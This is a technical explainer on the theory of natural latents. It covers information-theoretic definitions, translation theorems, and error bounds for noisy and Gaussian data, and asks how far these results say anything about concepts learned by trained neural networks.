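# Natural Latents and Trained Neural Networks: Critiques of the Gap Between the Mathematics and Learned Representations

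## What are natural latents, and what were they meant to say about neural networks?

The theory of natural latents is a mathematical account of when a concept in one mind has a counterpart in another. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), introduced it at the end of 2023. Roughly, a natural latent summarizes everything that two parts of the world have in common, and nothing else. Temperature is the standard example. If you measure the temperature at one end of a tank of gas, you know the temperature at the other end, but nothing about where any particular molecule there is.

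Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that two reasoners who make the same predictions about such parts can translate these summaries into each other's terms, provided that each reasoner's internal variables fully account for the connection between the parts. They hope the same mathematics will help people find human concepts inside neural networks. Critics object that the theorems deal with a few random variables with a known joint distribution, while a trained network is an enormous function whose internal variables nobody has specified.

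### Four quantities from information theory

A random variable is a quantity with a probability attached to each value it can take. For example, in a simple model of a gas, the state $T$ is either cold or hot, with probability 1/2 each.

The entropy of $T$, written $H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$, measures uncertainty about $T$ in bits. Here it is 1 bit. If the gas were hot nine times out of ten, it would be about 0.47 bits, and if the gas were always hot, it would be zero. The conditional entropy $H(T\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $T$ that remains after someone learns $Y$. It is zero exactly when $Y$ determines $T$.

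Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, $I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\mid Y)$. A thermometer that always reads correctly gives 1 bit about the crude gas, and one that is wrong one time in ten gives $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The conditional version, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, measures how much learning $Y$ still reduces uncertainty about $X$ once $Z$ is known.

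The last quantity, KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same variable: $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It measures, in bits, how much worse $Q$ predicts data from $P$ than $P$ itself does, on average. If a forecaster gives "hot" a probability of 3/4 when the true figure is 1/2, the divergence is about 0.21 bits per forecast. Mutual information is a special case, in which $P$ is the joint distribution of two variables and $Q$ treats them as independent. This is why Wentworth and Lorell can state all their errors in bits.

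### Latents, mediation and redundancy

The observables $X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_n$ are the random variables that a model predicts. For the gas, $X_1$ is the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one chunk, and $X_2$ is the same for another chunk some distance away. Both chunks are inside a rigid sealed tank at equilibrium, and the temperature is unknown beforehand.

A latent is a variable, $\Lambda$, that a model uses to explain the observables, $X$. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent as a rule, $P[\Lambda\mid X]$, that gives the distribution of $\Lambda$ for each state of the observables. For temperature, the rule is deterministic, since it averages the energy of the molecules. For the unknown bias of a die, the rule gives the posterior distribution over biases for each set of rolls. The distribution of the observables stays fixed, so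 two people who agree on all their predictions but still think differently can differ only in these rules.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of each other once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1, X_2\mid\Lambda] = P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

The two chunks of gas are correlated when the temperature is unknown, since fast molecules in one make fast molecules in the other more likely. Given the temperature, they are independent to a very good approximation, because chaotic motion destroys any other information that one chunk carries about a distant one. For two observables, the mediation error is $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, the number of bits of information they still share once the latent $\Lambda$ is known.

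The word "distant" matters. Neighbouring chunks exchange molecules across their common boundary, and temperature does not account for that. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), a less technical companion post, the remedy is to choose chunks that are far enough apart, in the expectation that many such choices will lead to the same latent. The physical set-up matters too. If the gas sits in a piston that exchanges heat and matter with its surroundings, temperature alone no longer makes the chunks independent, and the latent has to include pressure and number density as well. (Any two of the three will do, because the ideal gas law supplies the third.)

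Redundancy comes in two forms. Under the deterministic form, each observable alone suffices to determine the latent, so there are functions with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The redundancy error is the largest of the leftover uncertainties $H(\Lambda\mid X_j)$. Temperature has a low redundancy error because even a small chunk of gas contains so many molecules that their average energy gives a very precise estimate of it.

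The stochastic form of redundancy is weaker than the deterministic form. It allows $\Lambda$ to contain randomness that the observables don't determine, and requires only that either observable alone gives the same distribution over $\Lambda$ as both together: $P[\Lambda\mid X_1,X_2] = P[\Lambda\mid X_1] = P[\Lambda\mid X_2]$. Suppose $\Lambda$ is the temperature of a gas together with the toss of a fair coin in another room. Neither chunk of gas reveals the coin, so this latent fails deterministic redundancy with an error of one bit. It still satisfies stochastic redundancy, because the two chunks together give no more information about the coin than either one alone, which is none.

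The deterministic and stochastic forms differ more when there are more than two observables. The September 2025 paper uses the deterministic form and illustrates it with the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any one small patch of the bike. The March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* used the stochastic form, which requires only that removing any single pixel loses no information about the colour.

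Either condition is easy to satisfy by itself. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant over anything, and the complete microscopic state of the gas mediates between any two chunks of it. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, so it must include everything the chunks share (mediation) and nothing specific to one of them (redundancy). Many sets of observables have no natural latent.

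### Alice and Bob

The September 2025 paper starts from W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while having completely different internal structures. So agreement about data does not, in general, imply agreement about concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell frame the worry as a problem about two Bayesian agents, which hold their beliefs as probabilities. Alice has a model $M^A$ with latent $\Lambda^A$, and Bob has a model $M^B$ with latent $\Lambda^B$. They have the same predictive distribution, $P[X\mid M^A] = P[X\mid M^B]$, and they agree on how to divide $X$ into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents may differ in any other way, including in their beliefs about other parts of the world.

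Suppose Alice describes the gas by its temperature, while Bob, who has never heard of temperature, tracks the path of every molecule in the region between the two chunks. Both latents explain why the chunks resemble each other. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without having to examine how Bob represents the gas internally.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

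The central theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables, and another latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same observables in the deterministic sense, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

*Natural Latents: The Math* describes $\Lambda$ as a pipe, the only channel through which $X_1$ and $X_2$ share information. $\Lambda'$ is information present in both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must have come through the pipe, and anyone who can see what is in the pipe can read it off. If $\Lambda$ is the temperature of a gas, for example, $\Lambda'$ might be whether the gas is above 50°C. $\Lambda$ still determines $\Lambda'$ if it also includes something unrelated, such as a die roll.

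With two observables and no approximation, the proof takes two steps.

1. By redundancy, $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1)$ and also $\Lambda' = f_2(X_2)$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so any function of $X_1$ is independent of any function of $X_2$ given $\Lambda$. Therefore $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$.
2. A variable that is independent of itself cannot vary. If some value has probability $p$, independence requires $p = p\cdot p$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Once $\Lambda$ is known, then, $\Lambda'$ has a single possible value, which is what it means for $\Lambda$ to determine it.

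In the notation of entropy the whole argument fits on one line:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda) = I\big(f_1(X_1);f_2(X_2)\mid\Lambda\big) \le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) = 0.$$

With more than two observables, any two of them can be used. When the conditions hold only approximately, a version of the inequality still holds with error terms on the right, and the main question is then how large those terms are.

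Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of conditional independence. The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof, and adds that nearly the same derivation works if entropy is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The Kolmogorov version is useful to anyone who doubts that Alice's and Bob's latents have a joint distribution, since they belong to separate models. In the exact deterministic case, this doubt is easy to answer because Alice's latent is a function of the observables, so Bob can compute it inside his own model and compare it with his own latent there.

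The stochastic form has no such answer, and its theorem needs the extra assumption that the two latents are independent given the observables. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose Bob's latent contains the temperature and a private random bit, and Alice's latent is that same bit, flipped whenever a certain molecule in $X_1$ is in the left half of its chunk. On its own, Alice's latent looks like a coin toss, so neither chunk is informative about it and stochastic redundancy holds. But combined with Bob's bit, it reveals which half the molecule is in, which Bob's latent alone does not. Resampling Alice's latent from $P[\Lambda^A\mid X]$ with new randomness fixes this by making it independent of Bob's latent given $X$.

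In the exact case, a natural latent can also be converted back to the deterministic form. The March 2025 version does this by replacing $\Lambda$ with the distribution $P[\Lambda\mid X_1]$, treated as a variable. For the temperature-plus-coin latent, that distribution specifies the temperature and gives the coin fifty-fifty odds, so the new variable keeps the temperature and discards the result of the coin flip.

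### The translation guarantee and its converse

If Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it. Bob's latent is a mediator, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. For example, someone who has memorized the list of trajectories can work out the temperature from it.

Two corollaries follow. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other one. Second, if both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

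The translatability theorem adds the converse, that natural latents are the *only* mediating latents for which Alice can have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. To have the guarantee, Alice's latent must be a function of every latent Bob might use, so it must be a function of $X_1$. By the same reasoning it must be a function of $X_2$, and these two requirements together are deterministic redundancy.

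Suppose Alice's latent were the temperature plus the speed of one molecule in the second chunk. It would still mediate, but a Bob who memorised only the first chunk could not recover that molecule's speed, so the guarantee would fail.

The converse is a worst-case result. Alice needs a natural latent to guarantee that translation succeeds for *every* Bob who satisfies the assumptions. Translation may succeed without one for a particular Bob, because he may happen to track the same molecule. A trained network is one particular Bob, so a human concept that is not a natural latent may still have a good counterpart in that network, though the theorem gives no reason to expect one. The guarantee also doesn't cover how hard the translating function is to compute, which matters when Bob's latent is a complicated pattern of activations.

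### The hope for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to understand "the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities" (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell divide this task into two parts. The first, which they regard as conceptually easy and common, is to reduce a network to a simpler equivalent circuit. The second, which they regard as harder and more valuable, is to match something inside the network to something outside it that people also have a concept of.

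Their illustration replaces Bob with a network. Alice treats a sequence of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and the network has learned to predict the same numbers by some opaque method. Let $X_1$ be the first hundred numbers and $X_2$ the next hundred. The die's bias approximately mediates between them, and Alice can estimate it reasonably well from either hundred. If an interpretability researcher finds activation vectors that also mediate between the two hundreds, those vectors must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If she finds directions whose activations she can estimate from either hundred alone, the bias must contain nearly all the information in those activations, though they may contain less than the bias does (perhaps only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up). Activations that meet both conditions are the bias, up to relabelling and a small error.

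This is appealing because the researcher could use a theorem to establish what the activations represent, instead of relying on a label that seemed to fit some examples.

This matters a great deal to Wentworth and Lorell because human values concern things like friends and trees, which are latents in people's models of the world, not arrangements of quantum fields. To act on those values, an AI system needs something inside it that corresponds to the same latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) describes a plan to first understand abstraction and agency well enough for interpretability to work robustly, and then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target to aim it at.

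They also have reasons to expect a match. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues from how people learn words. There are $2^{2^{8000000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", far too many for labelled examples to narrow down, yet people grasp what someone means by "dog" after one to five examples. People must therefore form nearly all of the concept before they hear the word, by noticing the same statistical patterns. The September paper adds that different neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations, and that researchers can sometimes merge them successfully.

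This evidence supports convergence more than it supports the mathematics. In *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's earlier work on the subject, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) separated two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The first could be true even if the second is false. They also found mixed evidence for the first. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but some of their features are idiosyncratic, and networks with the same architecture and data order have learned different representations of the same algebraic task.

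The theorems also do not establish that a network will use a natural latent when one exists. The September paper suggests that a system with limited bandwidth should favour the smallest mediator, and that a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should favour information it can recover from any of them. Both claims are plausible, and Wentworth and Lorell present them as things one should "intuitively expect". They also call natural latents a fairly low-level tool, and they expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need larger structures made of several latents, each natural over different variables.

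### What a trained network supplies

In the die example, a researcher "finds" activations that mediate, but finding them is most of the difficulty. A trained network has weights, which are the numbers set by training; activations, which are the vectors, often thousands of numbers long, that each layer produces for each input; and an overall function from inputs to outputs.

Networks differ in how much of the theorem's setting they provide. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying these along a text gives a probability for the whole text, so the model has a predictive distribution over stretches of text. An image classifier gives the probability of a label for a given picture, but not of one patch of the picture given another, so someone else has to supply that distribution. Neither network comes with a division of the data into $X_1$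 and $X_2$, or with some of its numbers marked as $\Lambda$.

To apply the guarantee to a trained network, a researcher would have to supply several things that the theorems take as given. The data must contain latents that at least approximately satisfy mediation and redundancy, despite noise. The errors must stay small as the number of variables grows from two to the thousands that a network handles. The result must hold even though a network and a person never make exactly the same predictions. The researcher must specify which parts of the input are the observables and which function of the activations is the latent. There must also be a test, feasible at the scale of a real model, that could provide evidence against the claim that a given activation is a natural latent. Critics object that without these steps the theorems, though correct, guarantee nothing about any actual network.

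## Can a natural latent exist in noisy data?

Exact natural latents almost never exist in noisy data. Information theorists worked out why in the 1970s, while studying what two correlated variables have in common. Approximate natural latents often exist, but their errors have a minimum size that depends on the kind of data. The minimum is tiny for a slightly noisy coin toss, but for a pair of closely correlated Gaussian variables, at least one of the errors is always about a fifth of a bit or more.

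### Two meanings of "what they share"

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) introduces the two classical answers with a pair of examples. In one, two perception systems at a road junction label the same passing objects. System A has a single label for cars, while System B distinguishes sedans from SUVs. An engineer wants the finest common set of labels that can be determined from either system's output alone. That set is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

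The entropy of this finest common label is the Gács–Körner common information, which Peter Gács and János Körner defined in 1973:

$$K(X_1;X_2) = \max_\Lambda H(\Lambda)\quad\text{such that}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The constraint is deterministic redundancy, so $K$ is the size of the largest exactly redundant latent.

In the other example, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the voice accounts for everything the recordings have in common. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked how little information a variable can carry and still explain all the dependence:

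$$C(X_1;X_2) = \min_\Lambda I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)\quad\text{such that}\quad I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0.$$

Here the constraint is exact mediation, and the Wyner common information $C$ is the size of the smallest exact mediator.

Mutual information always lies between them:

$$K(X_1;X_2)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2)\;\le\; C(X_1;X_2).$$

If both observables determine $\Lambda$, then $I(X_1;X_2) = H(\Lambda) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, so $H(\Lambda)$ cannot exceed the mutual information. If $\Lambda$ mediates, $X_1$ provides no information about $X_2$ beyond what $\Lambda$ provides, so $H(\Lambda)$ must be at least the mutual information.

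If a latent meets both constraints exactly, then $K$, $I(X_1;X_2)$ and $C$ are equal. Redundancy makes $H(\Lambda)$ at most $K$, while mediation removes the last term of the equation above and leaves $H(\Lambda) = I(X_1;X_2)$. So $K$ is at least the mutual information, and since it can't be more, the two are equal. The latent is also a mediator of that size, so $C$ has the same value. Conversely, if $K$ equals the mutual information, the finest common label mediates and is therefore a natural latent. Banerjee and Griffith (2015) show in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* that the stochastic form of redundancy leads to the same condition, so weakening redundancy in that way doesn't make exact natural latents more common.

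Data meet the condition only if each observable splits into a part $V$ that is identical in both observables and a private part, and the private parts are independent given $V$. For example, if $A$, $B$ and $C$ are separate coin tosses, with $X_1 = (A,B)$ and $X_2 = (A,C)$, then $A$ is an exact natural latent.

### What one per cent of noise does

Let $X_1$ be a fair coin toss, and let $X_2$ be a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two differ one time in 200. Without noise, their mutual information and Gács–Körner common information are both 1 bit. With this noise, the mutual information falls to 0.955 bits and the common information falls to zero.

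We can see why by drawing a line between each value of $X_1$ and every value of $X_2$ that can occur with it. A label that can be computed with certainty from either variable alone must be the same at both ends of every line. Without noise, there are two separate lines, heads to heads and tails to tails, and they can have different labels. With noise, heads can also occur with tails, so the lines connect all four values and the label must be constant. This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities, so one disagreement in a billion would have the same effect as one in 200.

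| Share of copies replaced | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |

Pooling many observations doesn't help. Gács and Körner let each side see its half of a long run of such pairs, and required only that the chance of disagreement shrink to zero as the run gets longer. Banerjee and Griffith explain that the two sides can still agree on only $K$ bits per toss, which here is zero. The title of the 1973 paper, *Common Information is Far Less Than Mutual Information*, refers to this result.

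Noise rules out an exact natural latent here, but the original toss, $\Lambda = X_1$, is still an approximate one. It mediates exactly, $X_1$ determines it, and anyone who sees only $X_2$ has 0.045 bits of uncertainty left about it, so its error is 0.045 bits. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in their theorems, so the absence of exact natural latents doesn't refute them. It does mean that only the approximate theorems apply to real data, and that we need to know how large the errors are.

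### A sum rule for the errors

The stochastic redundancy error for $X_1$ is $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$, the number of bits $X_2$ adds about the latent once $X_1$ is known. The error for $X_2$ is $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$. An identity connects these two errors to the mediation error for any latent over any pair of observables.

The derivation uses only the chain rule, under which the information two variables give together is the information from one plus whatever the other adds to it.

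1. Apply the rule to what both observables reveal about the latent:
$$I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) = I(\Lambda;X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2).$$
2. Apply it to what $\Lambda$ and $X_1$ together reveal about $X_2$, taking them in both orders:
$$I(X_1;X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$
3. Solve each equation for its redundancy error and add the results. The term $I(\Lambda;X_2)$ cancels, which leaves
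$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

*On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) uses this identity in an appendix to derive a bound, and Banerjee and Griffith state the special case of exact mediation. For natural latents, the identity means that the total redundancy error equals the information the latent carries beyond what the observables share, plus the part of their dependence it does not explain.

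If mediation is exact, the last term of the rule is zero and the smallest mediator carries $C$ bits, so the two redundancy errors add up to at least $C - I(X_1;X_2)$. For the coin with 1% noise, this lower bound is 0.04 bits, or 0.02 bits per observable. With 10% noise, it is 0.11 bits per observable.

Requiring exact redundancy produces a much larger error. The mediation error is then at least $I(X_1;X_2) - K$, which for the coin with 1% noise is all 0.955 bits of the mutual information. So with noisy discrete data, it makes sense to keep mediation exact or nearly exact and accept a small redundancy error.

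*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* gives a similar account, in terms of entropy, for latents that are functions of the observables. It argues that, among such latents with a given entropy, both kinds of error are smallest when the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable is largest. Raising the entropy then reduces the mediation error and increases the redundancy errors. The post suggests that maximizing this sum by computer may be easier than working with the two conditions directly.

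### The exact tradeoff for Gaussian variables

Explicit formulas for these quantities are rare, but Gaussian variables have them. If two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly Gaussian with a correlation $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, no function of one can have a correlation above $\rho$ with any function of the other, a classical result that Karakasis and Saad review. So no non-constant function of $X_1$ always equals a function of $X_2$, and $K$ is zero. An exact natural latent would therefore have to be a constant, which would require the observables to be independent. Since they are correlated, no exact natural latent exists.

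The smallest exact mediator is a Gaussian variable $\Lambda$ that contributes equally to both observables:

$$X_1 = \sqrt{\rho}\,\Lambda + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N_1,\qquad X_2 = \sqrt{\rho}\,\Lambda + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. Each observable is a noisy measurement of $\Lambda$. Someone who sees $X_1$ is uncertain about $\Lambda$ with variance $1-\rho$, and seeing $X_2$ as well divides that variance by $1+\rho$. Dividing the variance of a Gaussian by some factor is worth half the base-2 logarithm of the factor in bits, so the redundancy error is

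$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)\quad\text{per observable.}$$

The sum rule gives the same answer, since here $C - I(X_1;X_2) = \log_2(1+\rho)$.

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the error rises towards half a bit, even though the observables become more alike. This happens because a second measurement as good as the first halves the variance, however precise the first was. The error vanishes only when $\rho$ is exactly 1, because the two measurements are then identical.

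A latent can do better on redundancy if it leaves some of the dependence unexplained. Let $r$ be the correlation that remains between the observables once $\Lambda$ is known. The mediation error is then $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-r^2}$. Sula and Gastpar proved that the smallest latent with at most this mediation error carries

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{(1+\rho)(1-r)}{(1-\rho)(1+r)}\ \text{bits},$$

and that no latent of any kind, Gaussian or otherwise, can do it with less. Putting this into the sum rule makes most of the factors cancel. The smallest redundancy error per observable, when the two are equal, is

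$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is the cost of exact mediation. With $r = \rho$ the latent explains nothing and has no redundancy error.

When $r$ is small, allowing a little mediation error reduces the redundancy error by much more, because the mediation error grows with $r^2$ while the redundancy error falls in proportion to $r$. At $\rho = 0.9$, leaving 0.07 of the 1.20 shared bits unexplained cuts the redundancy error from 0.46 bits to 0.27.

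The best balanced latent makes the mediation error equal to each redundancy error. Setting the two formulas equal gives $r = \rho/(1+\rho)$ and an error of $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{1+2\rho}$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, this error tends to $\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac43$, about 0.21 bits. Any other latent over the same pair has at least one error as large as the balanced latent's error.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Mutual information | Redundancy error under exact mediation | Best balanced error | Balanced error as share of mutual information |
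|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 4.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 5% |

These limits also apply to deterministic redundancy, where the observables are supposed to determine the latent, because the leftover uncertainty $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is always at least $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$.

### The biased die

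The half-bit limit also appears outside the Gaussian case, in Wentworth and Lorell's example of the biased die. Suppose Alice sees one run of rolls and Bob sees another of the same length. The bias mediates exactly between the runs, and its redundancy error is the information Bob's run would add to what Alice already knows about the bias.

In the simplest version, each roll counts only as a six or not a six, and every probability of a six is equally likely beforehand. The redundancy error is 0.42 bits with 10 rolls in each run, 0.49 with 100, and 0.499 with 1,000. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and roughly halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her about half a bit more information about the probability of a six, whether she starts with a hundred rolls or a million.

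A full six-sided die has a higher limit, 2.5 bits, because it has five probabilities to estimate (the sixth follows from the others). So even in the theory's own example, more data never makes the redundancy error small in absolute terms. These figures apply when the latent is the bias itself. A latent that leaves a little of the dependence unexplained could have a smaller redundancy error, as in the Gaussian case.

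### How small is small?

In the die example, an error of half a bit is harmless for most purposes, even though the variable is supposed to be recoverable from either run alone. Alice may know the chance of a six to within a thousandth, and adding Bob's run would narrow that to about seven ten-thousandths. The information that the two runs share also grows with the number of rolls, from 0.8 bits with 10 rolls each to 3.9 bits with 1,000, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of it.

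The opposite problem arises when observables share very little information. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error equals the mutual information between the observables, which is only 0.21 bits at $\rho = 0.5$. A researcher who accepted any latent with errors below 0.25 bits would therefore accept a constant as a natural latent of this pair. An error in bits means little without the mutual information for comparison, and in a trained network researchers have to estimate that too.

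Even the ratio can mislead, because a bit about the ninth decimal place counts as much as a bit about the first. In the tank of gas example, if each chunk gives the temperature to within a millionth of a degree and the latent is the temperature rounded to the nearest thousandth, either chunk nearly always determines the latent, and the deterministic redundancy error is about 0.003 bits. But the chunks also share information about the digits lost to rounding, so the mediation error is more than seven bits. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but raises the redundancy error. If the temperature and the measurement errors are Gaussian, no latent gets every error below about a fifth of a bit.

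None of these errors matters to someone who only wants to know whether the gas is hot, but the theory's error measure can't show this because it doesn't account for which distinctions are useful. She could choose a precision in advance, round the observables to it, and look for a natural latent over the rounded values. That choice is easy for temperature, but nobody knows beforehand which precision is meaningful for a direction in a network's activations.

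The half-bit limit also doesn't apply to everything. The noisy coin's redundancy error under exact mediation goes to zero as the noise does, and is 0.02 bits at 1% noise. A slightly noisy copy of a coin toss recovers nearly all of its one bit, but a Gaussian quantity has endless digits, and some of them are always just beyond the precision of a single observable.

This is encouraging for concepts that are close to discrete, such as whether a picture contains a dog. If each half of the picture shows enough of the animal, each half almost completely determines the answer, so redundancy is easy to satisfy. But "dog" alone is a poor mediator, because the two halves also share the fur colour, the angle of the light and the size of the animal. A latent that explains these shared features has to include continuous quantities, which bring back the kind of error that the Gaussian formula describes.

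### When there are many shared features

Real observables share many features. For two Gaussian vectors, canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936, finds coordinates that split the vectors into independent pairs, with correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots\ge\rho_n$ within the pairs. Sula and Gastpar showed how the smallest latent should divide an allowed mediation error among these pairs. Conditioning on this latent reduces every correlation above a single level $r$ to exactly $r$, and the latent ignores every pair with a correlation below $r$.

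Gastpar and Sula (2020) worked out the thresholds at which features drop out of the best latent in *Common Information Components Analysis*. For three features with correlations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which together share 1.59 bits, the best latent includes all three if the allowed mediation error is below 0.20 bits. Between 0.20 and 0.71 bits, it leaves out the weakest. Between 0.71 and 1.59 bits, it keeps only the strongest, and at 1.59 bits it keeps none.

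This suggests a testable prediction about networks. The correlation between two parts of the world usually falls as they get farther apart. If networks form the best approximate natural latents for a fixed error tolerance, then as the distance grows, a concept that covers both parts should lose its features one at a time, weakest first, rather than become vaguer in every respect at the same rate.

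In the formula, the amount of information that the latent carries about a feature shrinks smoothly to zero as the level $r$ approaches that feature's correlation. For the feature with correlation 0.6, the latent carries 1 bit when $r$ is 0, 0.21 bits when $r$ is 0.5, and only 0.02 bits when $r$ is 0.59. So although the number of features changes in steps, a probe that measures how well the activations encode each feature would find a gradual decline that ends at a definite point. Noisy measurements could make that endpoint hard to distinguish from ordinary fading. The prediction also assumes that training finds optimal latents, which the Gaussian theorems do not address.

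### What the formulas leave out

The sum rule applies to every distribution, but the tradeoff curve does not. For other distributions, the relaxed version of Wyner's quantity still gives the smallest possible total redundancy error. This quantity is the size of the smallest latent with at most a given mediation error, and its value is usually unknown. Even for the noisy coin, Gastpar and Sula reported in 2020 that nobody had an exact formula, only a bound and a conjecture. Images and text are far from Gaussian, and nobody can write down their joint distribution.

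The formulas also give a lower bound on the errors of any latent over two observables, and a network's own latents may have much larger errors. Adding a third observable can change whether a natural latent exists. Karakasis and Saad describe a case with three independent variables $U$, $V$ and $T$, in which each of three observables contains two of them (plus some private noise): $X_1$ has $U$ and $V$, $X_2$ has $V$ and $T$, and $X_3$ has $T$ and $U$. Every pair of observables has an exact natural latent, which is the variable they share. But no variable is present in all three, so the deterministic form allows no natural latent over the whole set, even though the shared parts have no noise. If redundancy requires only that dropping any one observable loses no information about the latent, the combination of $U$, $V$ and $T$ is an exact natural latent, since each variable appears in two observables.

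## How do the errors grow with the number of variables?

The errors in the mediator theorem add up to a small total for two observables, but with thousands of them the proven bound can grow in proportion to their number, and sometimes the true error does too. As a remedy, Wentworth and Lorell propose grouping the variables into two large blocks. This often helps a lot, but somebody has to choose the blocks, and different choices can give different latents.

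### Two observables

The exact theorem says that a mediator $\Lambda$ determines any redundant latent $\Lambda'$. In the approximate form, $\Lambda$ may leave some uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, but no more than the sum of three errors:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_1) + H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the mediation error of $\Lambda$, and the other two are the redundancy errors of $\Lambda'$. If neither redundancy error exceeds $\epsilon_{red}$, the bound is $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$, which is how Wentworth and Lorell state it.

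The algebraic proof in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows where each term comes from. Once $\Lambda$ and $X_1$ are both known, at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remain. The rest of the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ is the information $X_1$ provides about $\Lambda'$ when $\Lambda$ is already known. If $\Lambda'$ were an exact function of $X_2$, this could not exceed the information $X_1$ provides about $X_2$ given $\Lambda$, which is the mediation error. Since $X_2$ only nearly determines $\Lambda'$, the proof adds another $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$ bits to the bound.

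Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias, $\Lambda$, is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. $\Lambda$ mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is $\Lambda'$. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly, and the second nearly always does, because both batches have the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

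The redundancy error for the second batch is 0.058 bits. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the median only when the coin is within 0.03 of fair. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty about the median is then roughly one bit, so a rough estimate of the error is 0.06 bits.

With $\epsilon_{med}=0$ and $\epsilon_{red}=0.058$, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch has none. Keeping the two errors separate, which the paper leaves as an exercise, halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is lower still, about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation, and someone guessing the median from the bias would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. The stated bound is therefore nearly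 three times too high, but still low enough to be useful.

### Where the factor of n comes from

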